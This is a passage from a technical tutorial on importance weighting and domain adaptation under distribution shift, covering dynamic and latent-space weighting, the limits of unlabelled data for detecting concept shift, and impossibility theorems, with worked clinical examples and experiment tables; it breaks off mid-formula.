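For images and text, the weights depend heavily on how the inputs are represented. Two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel if the camera moved slightly, while photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa may have similar pixel values. Kernel mean matching relies on distances between inputs, so on raw pixels it compares backgrounds and lighting as much as content. The hidden layers of a trained network usually represent the input better and with far fewer numbers. A small residual network, for example, can reduce an image of 3,072 numbers to 64 features.

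### Why weights and features depend on each other

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing weights from the network's features creates a circular dependency. A developer needs weights to train the network for deployment, but needs a trained network to compute good weights.

One solution is to train a first network without weights, compute the weights once from its features, and train a second network with them. Fang and colleagues call this static importance weighting. Its weakness is that the first network learns features that are useful for the source population. If only 1% of source patients are old, learning the features that distinguish them does little to reduce the training loss, so weights computed from the network's features may correct poorly for age.

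Features can replace the original data without changing the weights if the transformation π that produces them is fixed, deterministic and invertible. Fang and colleagues prove that, for z = π(x, y),

```
p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = p_t(z) / p_s(z)
```

A fixed, deterministic and invertible network leaves the density ratio unchanged for the same reason that a change of units does. Converting a measurement from kilograms to pounds divides both densities by 2.2, so their ratio stays the same. The network is fixed if it does not change while the weights are being computed, deterministic if random components such as dropout are off, and invertible if two different cases never get the same features.

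Invertibility is the hardest condition to meet, because 64 numbers cannot encode every possible image. They could encode every realistic image if real images varied in at most 64 independent ways. Even then, the network would have to be reasonably good to compress the images without giving different ones the same features, so the circular dependency returns.

### Dynamic importance weighting in one mini-batch

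Fang and colleagues' solution is dynamic importance weighting, which updates the weights and the network in turn. Every weight starts at 1, and the network may first train for a few epochs without weighting. After that, each mini-batch goes through four steps:

1. The current network processes a batch of source examples and a batch of deployment examples.
2. With the network held fixed, the method records either the hidden features or the loss of each example.
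3. Kernel mean matching, with its usual cap on each weight and an average close to 1, finds weights that make the source batch resemble the deployment batch.
4. The method multiplies each source loss by its weight and updates the network by gradient descent, treating the weights as constants.

The matching takes little compute because a batch of 256 source examples needs only a 256 × 256 matrix. But small batches make the weights noisy, and Fang and colleagues suggest averaging each new weight with its previous value if this becomes a problem.

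The choice in step 2 determines which deployment data the method needs:

| What the method matches | Deployment data needed | Shift it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden features, all classes together | Unlabelled inputs | Covariate shift |
| Hidden features within each class, with the resulting weights multiplied by p_t(y)/p_s(y) | Labelled examples | Any shift, given overlap and suitable features |
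| Losses | Labelled examples | Any shift in principle, but only approximately |

Hidden features are functions of x alone, so matching them across all classes does not account for any change in p(y|x). Matching within each class uses the labels but leaves few examples per class. With 100 classes, a batch of 256 contains only two or three examples of each. Fang and colleagues did not use within-class matching on their 100-class dataset.

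A loss combines the input and its label in a single number, so the method doesn't have to divide the batch by class. Suppose 30% of source labels are wrong, and the network's loss is about 0.2 on correctly labelled examples and 2.5 on wrongly labelled ones. If all the deployment labels are correct, the deployment examples have losses near 0.2. Matching then gives the wrongly labelled source examples a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, which are the correct importance weights.

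Matching losses can also miss a shift entirely. An untrained two-class network that gives every patient a 50% probability of illness has a loss of 0.69 on each of them. The method then gives every patient a weight of 1, even if the correct weights are 0.5 for young patients and 3 for old ones. This version can only separate groups on which the network's losses differ. It makes the weighted average loss match the average loss in deployment, but many sets of weights do that, and they can produce different gradient steps. Fang and colleagues accept this looser goal because the method computes new weights after every update.

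### Experiments with wrong labels

Fang and colleagues tested these methods on image datasets in which they had deliberately corrupted the training labels. In "pair-flip" noise, a wrong label is always the next class in a fixed order. In "symmetric" noise, it is equally likely to be any other class. The methods also had 1,000 correctly labelled images, which were part of the training set as well. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs on CIFAR-10:

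| Weights computed from | Computed | 30% pair-flip | 40% symmetric | 50% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Once | 45.0% | 44.3% | 42.8% |
| Hidden features of a fixed, pretrained network | Once | 74.6% | 65.6% | 62.8% |
| Hidden features of a fixed, pretrained network | Every batch | 82.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Hidden features of the network being trained | Every batch | 81.8% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
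| Losses of a fixed, pretrained network | Once | 80.5% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Losses of a fixed, pretrained network | Every batch | 81.7% | 75.3% | 69.7% |
| Losses of the network being trained | Every batch | 84.4% | 80.4% | 76.3% |

Weights computed from raw pixels did worse than no weights. With 40% symmetric noise, unweighted training reached 69.6%, while weighting by pixels did slightly worse than the 45.6% reached by training on only the 1,000 correctly labelled images. Static weights from hidden features also did worse than no weights at this noise level.

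The table only partly supports the explanation that static weights fail because their features are biased. With hidden features, most of the improvement came from recomputing the weights in every batch using the same biased features, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 78.2% at 40% noise. Updating the features added only 0.6 points. Recomputing the weights may help because each batch contains different deployment examples, so errors in the weights average out instead of lasting throughout training. When the weights were computed from losses instead, recomputing them from a fixed network did not help at this noise level, but updating the network did.

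The advantage of dynamic weights varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy with 40% symmetric label noise was 46.3% without weights, 47.4% with static loss-based weights and 53.7% with dynamic weights. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, static and dynamic weights performed about equally at the same noise level (88.7% and 88.3%). Random weights also raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, from 77.1% without weights to 84.6%, so part of the benefit may come simply from making wrong labels harder to memorise.

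The effect of these weights did not fade in the way Byrd and Lipton observed, partly because weights near zero effectively remove examples. Fang and colleagues also used weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation. By the end of training, the network predicted the true label for wrongly labelled images much more often than the wrong one.

The only concept shift in these experiments was synthetic label noise, which is unusually easy to correct with weights. The images have the same distribution in both populations, and the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. A network therefore tends to learn the correct pattern first, so the wrong labels stand out by their high losses. But if the source hospital never counts a condition as a complication and the deployment hospital always does, the source has no examples of that condition labelled as a complication, and weighting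 can't make up for their absence. A later extension, generalised importance weighting, addresses deployment cases that the source does not cover.

### Experiments with rare classes

In a second test, Fang and colleagues created a label shift in Fashion-MNIST. Eight classes had 4,000 training images each and two had 20 each, while all ten were equally common in the test data. The method used 10 labelled images per class from the balanced distribution and did not use the fact that only the class frequencies had changed.

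| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the 10 labelled images per class | 63.4% |
| Unweighted | 79.1% |
| Weights from raw pixels | 80.3% |
| Dynamic weights from losses | 81.4% |
| True weights | 80.2% |

Dynamic weights gained 2.3 points over unweighted training, and the standard deviations over five runs were about 1 point. The true weights, which are 160 for the rare classes and 0.8 for the others, gained only 1.1 points. The larger gain from dynamic weights is therefore unlikely to come from estimating the true weights more accurately.

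Mini-batches make such large weights hard to estimate. With batches of 256, nearly three-quarters of the batches contain no image from a rare class. If a batch contains one such image, a weight of only 51 is enough to give it the full 20% share of both rare classes. Fang and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 3.7 for the dynamic weights and 10.0 for the raw-pixel weights. Setting every weight to 1 would give about 5.6, so the dynamic weights recovered part of the correction. Their mean absolute error, however, was 0.46, higher than the 0.40 from setting every weight to 1.

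### Learning the weights and the predictor together

Neither set of experiments tested covariate shift, although dynamic weighting can in principle correct it with unlabelled inputs. Lu and colleagues describe a joint method designed for that case. It rests on a bound that holds for any function g(x) used as a weight:

```
½ R_t(h)² ≤ (E_s[g(x) ℓ(h(x), y)])² + m² E_s[(g(x) − w(x))²]
```

Here m is the largest possible loss. The first term is the squared weighted risk, and the second penalises errors in the weights. Unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate the second term up to a constant, using the same expansion as least-squares importance fitting. The usual two-step procedure minimises the second term and then the first. The joint method minimises their sum by alternately updating g and h, which can both be neural networks.

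In a simulated regression with 150 labelled source examples and 150 unlabelled deployment inputs, the average squared error was 0.145 without weights, 0.020 with flattened weights and 0.013 with the joint method. Noise in the labels accounts for 0.010 of each figure. The example has only one input variable, so it doesn't show whether the joint method can find good features.

### Keeping only what predicts the label

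An invertible transformation can make weights easier to estimate, but it can't make the true weights less variable. If small shifts in 40 inputs leave an effective sample size of only a handful, the true weights for an invertible set of features give the same effective sample size. Reducing the variation requires discarding information, ideally information unrelated to the label.

Features R(x) are called sufficient if the other details of x say nothing more about y once R(x) is known. Under covariate shift and overlap, p(y|R(x)) is then the same in both populations, so a developer can weight by the ratio of the feature distributions. For any features, this ratio is an average of the original weights:

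```
p_t(u) / p_s(u) = source average of w(x) over all inputs with R(x) = u
```

Suppose the two-group example also records whether a patient's room is on the ground floor, which is true of 50% of source patients and 90% of deployment patients. The floor has nothing to do with age, illness or the model's errors. The full weight multiplies each age weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for ground-floor patients and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the others:

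| | Ground floor | Other floors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Old | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

With 1,000 source patients, including the floor reduces the effective sample size from 500 to 305. Ten such irrelevant inputs would reduce it to about 4. Averaging over the floor restores the weights of 0.5 and 3 without biasing the estimated error.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* gives the exact saving for sufficient features and a fixed predictor that uses only those features:

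```
Var[w(x) ℓ] − Var[w_R(u) ℓ] = E_s[ℓ² Var(w(x) | u)]
```

where w_R(u) is the ratio of the feature distributions. The right-hand side can't be negative. For the diagnostic model, it means that including the floor increases the standard error of the unnormalised estimate from 1.87 to 2.42 percentage points.

Stojanov and colleagues had already combined importance weighting with dimension reduction in *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction* (2019). Their method looks for a low-dimensional projection of the inputs that is relevant to the label and estimates the density ratio there. The latent-space method extends the idea to features learned by a neural network, in three stages:

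1. Train a network R on labelled source data to produce features that depend strongly on the label. The objective rewards distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations, and penalises features whose distribution is far from a standard normal one.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish source from deployment features, and convert its odds into weights.
3. Train a predictor on the source features with these weights.

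Each stage uses separate data in the theoretical version. The features stay fixed after the first stage, so the weights do not affect them, unlike in dynamic weighting.

### What fewer dimensions do to the error rate

Discarding irrelevant inputs also makes the ratio easier to learn. Let p be the number of original inputs and d the number of features. Let n be the number of labelled examples for training the predictor, m the number of inputs for estimating the ratio, and β the smoothness of both the true relation and the log ratio. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds on the excess deployment risk are:

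| Weights from | Predictor from | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| d features | d features | n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+d)) |
| p inputs | d features | n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+p)) |
| p inputs | p inputs | n^(−β/(2β+p)) + m^(−β/(2β+p)) |

With β = 2, p = 100 and d = 5, halving the first bound takes about 23 times as much data, while halving the third takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as much. The second bound improves almost as slowly as the third, because the ratio still depends on all 100 inputs. These are upper bounds, so a method may do much better than its bound. The bounds assume that the learned features are exactly sufficient and that the density ratio has an upper limit and a positive lower limit.

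The latent-space paper proves, for one simplified model, that the gain remains when the features and weights are learned. All inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, but only one affects the label. In deployment, the density of input j is 1 + τ_j(2x_j − 1), and the predictor is a single constant probability. Each shifted irrelevant input multiplies the main error term of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ_j²/3, but does not affect latent weighting. Ten irrelevant inputs with τ_j = 0.5 more than double the error term. Unweighted training avoids this increase, but if the relevant input shifts, its error never falls to that of the best constant. The probability of choosing the wrong input as the feature falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples in the first stage.

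### A comparison on six datasets

The latent-space paper also compares the full method with versions that differ from it in one part. The Circle and Moon datasets are simulated, and Office-Caltech contains photographs of objects from four collections. The other three datasets are small and medical.

| Dataset | Features, with weights from features | Features, with weights from inputs | Features, unweighted | No features, with weights from inputs |
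|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| Moon | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 71.7% |
| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 50.6% |
| Breast cancer | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 37.0% |

Weights computed from features gave the highest accuracy on every dataset, but the lead was substantial only on Moon and Blood. On Breast cancer and Haberman, the lead equals exactly one case in 64 and one in 30, respectively, so it may be a single test patient in each. Weights computed from the original inputs gave lower accuracy on Moon than no weights. The experiments used flattened weights, which the theory does not cover, and Office-Caltech may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

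A further test compared latent weighting with ordinary training and nine other adaptation methods on Office-Caltech. When the networks started from random parameters and trained on three of the collections, latent weighting was the most accurate method, whichever collection was the target. When they started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, it was the least accurate on three of the four targets. On photographs from Amazon, for example, it reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training. This is a serious limitation, since developers usually start from pretrained networks. Latent weighting may have done worse here because its first stage damaged useful pretrained features, but the paper doesn't measure whether the features remained sufficient.

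### When the features leave out something important

Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, tested projecting the inputs onto fewer than four dimensions, and often only one. In a simulation with 12 inputs, of which two affected the label, a one-dimensional projection reduced the average test loss from 0.25 to 0.14 with 200 examples. Ordinary weighting did no better than no weighting. In a second simulation, however, the projection introduced severe bias, and results on real data were mixed.

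The bias arises because covariate shift in x need not remain covariate shift in the features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that p(y|features) averages p(y|x) over all the inputs that share those features. This average can change if the mix of those inputs changes.

Consider patients with a symptom that is equally common in both age groups. Among those who have it, 20% of the young and 60% of the old are ill, in both populations. Now suppose a network's features record the symptom but discard age. The probability of illness given the symptom is

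```
source:      0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%
deployment:  0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%
```

The features have turned a covariate shift into a concept shift. Because the symptom is equally common in both populations, every weight computed from the features is 1. If a model predicts that patients with the symptom are healthy, its estimated error on those patients is 28%, but its actual error is 44%.

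The usual checks on the weights would miss this if the developer applied them only to the features. The feature means match, a classifier cannot distinguish the populations, and the effective sample size is as high as possible. Features that give every patient the same value would also pass these checks. Wang and Rudin prove that, with the true weights, projecting the inputs never lowers the expected effective sample size, so a higher effective sample size is not evidence that the features are good.

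They also bound the bias by the product of how much the discarded information shifts among cases with the same features and how much the loss varies among those cases. Discarding the floor was harmless because the floor did not affect the loss, but discarding age was harmful because age both shifts and affects the risk of illness.

A developer can check for this problem in the labelled source data by testing whether adding the original inputs to the features improves label predictions. In the example, adding age would clearly help. Under covariate shift and overlap, features that are sufficient in the source are also sufficient in deployment. But the check is weak for groups that are rare in the source, and for images it requires a second network that can extract the information the first one left out.

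The weights can also use information that the predictor does not. Weighting by age gives the correct error of 0.8 × 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 3 × 60% = 44%, even for a model whose only input is the symptom. If a few recorded variables, such as age or hospital ward, are known to shift and affect the label, including them in the weights is safer than relying on a network to preserve them.

Johansson and colleagues suggest encouraging features from which the input can be approximately reconstructed. This protects against losing information, but it also preserves irrelevant differences that make the weights more variable.

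### Weighting the features or forcing them to match

Another family of methods tries to remove the difference between the populations from the features, so that no weights are needed. Their usual objective is

```
source risk + α × distance between the source and deployment feature distributions
```

The best-known example, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains one part of the network to tell the two populations apart and another part to produce features that prevent it from doing so. Latent weighting instead allows the feature distributions to differ and corrects for the difference.

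Forcing the feature distributions to match is risky when a useful input shifts. Because old patients are more common in deployment, features that reveal each patient's age cannot have the same distribution in both populations. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network to discard age, which caused the error in the example above.

Johansson and colleagues tested DANN on handwritten digits, keeping all ten digits in the source data and removing more and more of them from the deployment data. Ordinary training worked well because the source still covered every deployment case, but DANN became steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the researchers kept DANN's features and refitted the rest of the network with deployment labels, it performed almost as well as a network trained entirely on deployment data. In this experiment, the features had kept most of the information about the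 digits, but a predictor trained on source labels couldn't use it properly.

Matching can still help where weighting is impossible. A common benchmark trains on plain handwritten digits and tests on digits placed over colour photographs. No source image looks like a deployment image, so weights on the raw pixels are undefined. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier work reached over 55% accuracy by training on source data alone and over 80% with methods that also use unlabelled deployment images. With deployment labels, accuracy exceeds 95%.

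However, a network can achieve a low value of the matching objective and still fail in deployment. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, in which the label is 1 whenever the second input is positive. The inputs always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in deployment. Each input on its own has the same distribution in both populations and predicts the source labels perfectly. The matching objective is therefore zero whether a network keeps only the first input or only the second, but the first network is always wrong in deployment and the second makes no errors. A classifier trained to distinguish the two populations would reveal their lack of overlap if it used both inputs, but could not separate them using either one alone.

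## What unlabelled deployment samples cannot reveal

If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, even exactly correct weights can give a wrong estimate of the deployment error. More unlabelled inputs don't help, because different relations can fit them equally well.

### Two explanations of the same data

Suppose a clinic uses a rapid test for a disease. Half of the source patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The model predicts illness when the test is positive (x = 1). In the source, 55% of patients test positive and the model's error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. In deployment, 76% of patients test positive, and the clinic doesn't know which patients are ill.

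Under covariate shift, the weights are 0.76/0.55 = 1.38 for positive patients and 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 for negative ones. The model misclassifies healthy patients who test positive (10% of the source) and ill patients who test negative (5%). The estimated deployment error is therefore 1.38 × 10% + 0.53 × 5% = 16.5%.

Under label shift, the share of ill patients must have risen to 80%, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. The weights are then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the ill and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the healthy, and the estimated error is 0.4 × 10% + 1.6 × 5% = 12.0%.

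| Out of 1,000 deployment patients | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and ill | 622 | 720 |
| Positive and healthy (error) | 138 | 40 |
| Negative and ill (error) | 27 | 80 |
| Negative and healthy | 213 | 160 |
| Total errors | 165 | 120 |

Both columns contain 760 positive and 240 negative patients, so both are consistent with everything the clinic has observed. Yet the model has become worse than it was at 15% in one column and better in the other. Label shift is more plausible here because the disease causes the test result, but we know that from medicine, not from the data.

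Let a be the probability of illness after a positive test in deployment and b the probability after a negative one. The error is 0.76 × (1 − a) + 0.24 × b. Without any assumption, it can take any value from 0% (a = 1 and b = 0) to 100% (a = 0 and b = 1).

### When accuracy is identified

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a developer knows p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) exactly and makes some assumptions about the shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, its deployment accuracy is identified if and only if all this leaves just one possible p_t(y|x).

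One direction is immediate, since p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) together determine the error of every classifier. For the other, take two labels and suppose that two relations remain possible. Let q(x) and q′(x) be the probabilities of label 1 under each, and suppose they differ on a set of inputs that has positive probability in deployment. Choose the classifier f that predicts 0 where q(x) > q′(x) and 1 everywhere else. Where f predicts 0, its probability of error is q(x) under one relation and q′(x) under the other. Where it predicts 1, the probabilities are 1 − q(x) and 1 − q′(x). Subtracting gives

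```
error of f under q − error of f under q′ = ∫ |q(x) − q′(x)| p_t(x) dx > 0
```

So f has two possible accuracies, and nothing the developer knows can decide between them.

Covariate shift with overlap satisfies the condition, and so does label shift if the inputs distinguish the classes. But a developer who knows only that one of the two has occurred cannot determine deployment accuracy from unlabelled inputs, as in the clinic. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift, including their own method, average thresholded confidence, which counts the deployment inputs that receive a confident prediction.

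The proof chooses the classifier to suit the argument, so its conclusion may not hold for a particular model. In an example by Garg and colleagues, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the deployment inputs are a different mixture of the same two distributions. They state that every classifier then has a different error under covariate shift than under label shift. This is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier cuts halfway between the two means, it misclassifies the same share of each class, and by symmetry its deployment error equals its source error under both assumptions. The general conclusion still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ.

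Garg and colleagues also say that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best predictor, but it can be harder when the loss counts errors. In the clinic, the probability of illness is either 82% after a positive test and 11% after a negative one, or 95% and 33%. In both cases, the best rule is to predict illness exactly when the test is positive, so the clinic can know that it has the best model without knowing how often the model is wrong.

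### Changes that leave the inputs alone

If p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, no test on the inputs can detect it. The proof takes two lines:

```
Changed or not, n independent unlabelled inputs have the same density p(x_1) × ... × p(x_n).
Any test computed from them therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases.
```

If the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the input distribution stays the same, a test on unlabelled samples with a 5% false alarm rate will raise an alarm only 5% of the time, however large the sample and however harmful the change.

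Several papers from 2026 state versions of this limit. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) study image recognition when categories are redefined, for example when a factory tightens its tolerance for defects. The correct labels then change even though the images do not. They prove that if the old and new rules are equally likely beforehand, no method using only unlabelled images can guess which one is in force with an error rate below 1/2. Their system therefore also takes the text of the old and new definitions and a few newly labelled images.

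Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts the limit in a form that covers partial visibility. By Le Cam's inequality,

```
detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ δ
```

where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole unlabelled sample before and after the change. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) The proof above is the case δ = 0. Sanderink points out that δ = 0 requires more than each input keeping its own distribution. If share prices start to move together, for instance, the sample as a whole looks different even when each share on its own does not.

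Sanderink averaged predicted error scores over 10,000 images. The average distinguished corrupted from clean images with an AUC of 0.955, but the AUC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed. For a model that ranks shares, similar averages had an AUC of about 0.55 for identifying the days when the ranking failed. An index based on the shares' later returns, which are the labels here, reached 0.721.

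Results on credit and fraud data are similar. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used 1.37 million loans and changed only the relation between applicants and outcomes. Every label-free measure changed by exactly zero in every period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) corrupted labels in one direction while keeping p(x) fixed, and the detection rate was 0% in all five monitoring periods, even though the overall frequency of the labels also changed. These zeros were expected, because measures computed only from inputs and model scores could not have changed, but they are a useful check that the software contains no hidden route from the labels to the monitor.

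When a detector sees only inputs, a limit on its false alarms also limits its chance of detecting pure concept shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for models that predict from tables of data. It compares a deployment batch with K batches known to come from the source, and its probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the test's level. This bound holds whenever the deployment inputs follow the source distribution, whatever their labels, so it also applies under pure concept shift. With α = 5% and K = 99, the detector has at most a 6% chance of flagging such a shift.

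### Visible change, unknown harm

When p(x) changes too, a large enough unlabelled sample will reveal a change, but not its effect on the error. In the clinic, the rise in positive tests from 55% to 76% is obvious after a few dozen patients, but the error could be either higher or lower.

Solozobov's experiment altered loan applicants' characteristics in one scenario, and in another made the same alterations and also changed the outcomes. A monitor that uses only characteristics and scores cannot distinguish the two scenarios. Monitoring can also flag harmless changes. Solozobov reports that Eck and colleagues tested deployed supply chain models for changes in their data and found that every test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found plenty of attention to monitoring inputs and predictions,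 but only two sources that monitor the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Nguyen and colleagues try to raise alarms only for harmful shifts. Their signal is how easily a model can be retrained to contradict its own predictions on the new batch without losing accuracy on labelled source cases. This worked well on many datasets, but their proof that the signal appears covers only very severe shifts, and the proof's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

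Weighting can cause severe errors when the labels change unseen. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two problems with the same source data and the same deployment inputs. For example, the source inputs can be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while all deployment inputs lie above 0.9. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

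Unweighted training sets the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of source cases but predicts 0 for every deployment case. Weighted training uses only the source cases above 0.9, whose label is 1, and moves the threshold to 1, so it predicts 1 for every deployment case. Weighting therefore reduces the deployment error from 100% to 0% if the relation is unchanged, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the deployment labels have changed to 0, because the source labels it uses are then out of date.

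### Impossibility theorems under covariate shift

Even when p(y|x) has not changed, unlabelled inputs may not be enough. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that has labelled source data, unlabelled deployment inputs and a family of models. They examine three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The distance d between the input distributions is small. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and deployment give to a region where two models of the family disagree.
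- The joint error λ is small. It is the lowest sum of source error and deployment error that a single model of the family achieves.

Earlier work had shown that a model's deployment error is at most its source error plus d plus λ. If d and λ are both small, ordinary unweighted training therefore succeeds, and covariate shift is not needed. The two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other assumptions:

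| | Small λ and covariate shift | Small d and covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the family | On some set of inputs, the regions where the models predict 1 are nested and include more than two different regions | The VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs |
| Assumption that holds | λ ≤ ε | d ≤ ε |
| Result for every learner | Error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 | Error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 |

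The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Any family with a finite VC dimension qualifies if there are infinitely many inputs. In both theorems, for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution and a deployment input distribution such that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the assumptions and leads to the stated error.

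A blood measurement illustrates the idea behind the second theorem. Suppose the source hospital's device always reports an odd last digit, the new hospital's device always reports an even one, and all source patients are healthy. No value occurs at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds whether the new patients are all healthy or all ill. Threshold models can barely separate the two hospitals' values, so d is tiny. If the learner predicts illness for a share s of the new patients, its error is s if they are all healthy and 1 − s if they are all ill. These errors add up to 1, so the larger is at least 50%.

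The first theorem uses the same trick in the threshold example above. If the source and deployment inputs above 0.9 never coincide, the deployment labels there can be all 0 or all 1 without violating covariate shift. Thresholds of 0.7 and 1 each suit one of these cases and do reasonably well on the source, so λ is small in both. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled deployment data.

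These constructions violate overlap. Ben-David and colleagues respond that giving the missing inputs a tiny source probability would restore overlap without changing much else. A large enough source sample would then reveal the right labels, but the required sample size grows as that probability shrinks.

The assumption that similar patients have similar risks rules out the implausible case where the last digit of a measurement decides who is ill, but covariate shift does not include that assumption.

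### How many samples covariate shift can require

Extreme weights are not the only source of difficulty. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound for a problem that looks almost trivial. There are |X| possible inputs, covariate shift holds and no importance weight exceeds 2. All deployment cases have the same label, so the learner only has to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". The distance d for this family of two models is 0. Yet no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, if

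```
labelled source examples + unlabelled deployment inputs < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|]
```

With 40 yes/no characteristics, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. For ε = δ = 0.1, a combined sample of fewer than about 812,000 labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases is not enough, but a single labelled deployment case would be.

In one difficult case, the source inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, and the deployment inputs over an unknown half of them. Every input in the deployment half has the same label, either 0 or 1, and every other input has the opposite label. The true weights are 2 for inputs in the deployment half and 0 for the rest, so a learner who knew them could find the deployment label from a single source example with weight 2. Without the weights, the learner needs an input that occurs in both samples. With 400,000 examples in each sample,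 the expected number of such matches is only 0.15.

Estimating the weights is therefore the hard part. In the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) takes the result as evidence that learning the density ratio point by point may require unrealistically many deployment inputs. Practical estimation methods all assume that the ratio is simple or smooth in some way.

The bound can remain large even when the labelling rule is smooth. If each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1 and the rule is λ-Lipschitz, which limits how close together inputs with different labels can be (λ here is not the joint error), the bound becomes √[(λ + 1)^d (1 − 2(ε + δ))]. With d = 20 and λ = 3, this is again about 812,000.

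Ben-David and Urner also give methods for developers who have many unlabelled inputs. The number of labelled source examples these methods need depends on the VC dimension and the weights but not on |X|. One method discards the source examples in regions where no deployment input has appeared and trains on the rest. For a finite set of inputs, however, its guarantee requires an unlabelled sample many times larger than |X|, which is infeasible when there are a trillion possible inputs.

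Unlabelled inputs can also be necessary. Redko and colleagues describe three source points on a line, where the outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. A single linear boundary can classify the middle point and either outer point correctly, but not all three. If deployment contains the middle point and only one of the outer points, a few unlabelled inputs are enough to identify which one, which no amount of source data can do.

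### Typical cases and abstention

All these theorems concern the worst labelling rule that the assumptions allow. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that this gives too much weight to cases that are hard but rare. They assume covariate shift and a known probability distribution over the possible problems, and measure a learner's average error. The best learner predicts, for each deployment input, the label that is most probable given the data. For two labels, the average error of any learner is at least

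```
U²/4 + e²
```

where U is the average uncertainty about the deployment labels, in bits, and e is the error of the best learner. In the blood measurement example, if "all healthy" and "all ill" are equally probable for the new hospital, then U = 1 and e = 1/2, so the bound is 1/2 and nobody can beat guessing. If nearby values almost always share a label, U is close to 0 and the problem is easy. The difficulty now depends on the assumed probabilities, and the unlabelled inputs can't show whether those are right.

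A model that may decline to answer can have an error guarantee even when the source and deployment inputs do not overlap. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) builds on work by Goldwasser and colleagues that allows any pair of input distributions. With enough data, the model gives a wrong answer for at most a share ε of deployment cases and declines at most a share ε of source cases. The share it declines in deployment is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the input distributions. If the source contains only young patients and 60% of deployment patients are old, this distance is 0.6, so the model may have to decline all the old patients. The guarantee requires the true labelling rule to belong to a known family with limited VC dimension and to be the same in both populations, so it does not cover concept shift.

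### Bounding the change

A developer who can't rule out concept shift may still be able to limit it. For a given x, the total variation distance between the old and new label distributions is

```
TV(x) = ½ Σ_y |p_t(y|x) − p_s(y|x)|
```

With two labels, this is simply how much the probability of label 1 has changed. Weighting by p_t(x)/p_s(x) gives the deployment inputs their correct shares but uses the old label probabilities, so the error of the weighted estimate is

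```
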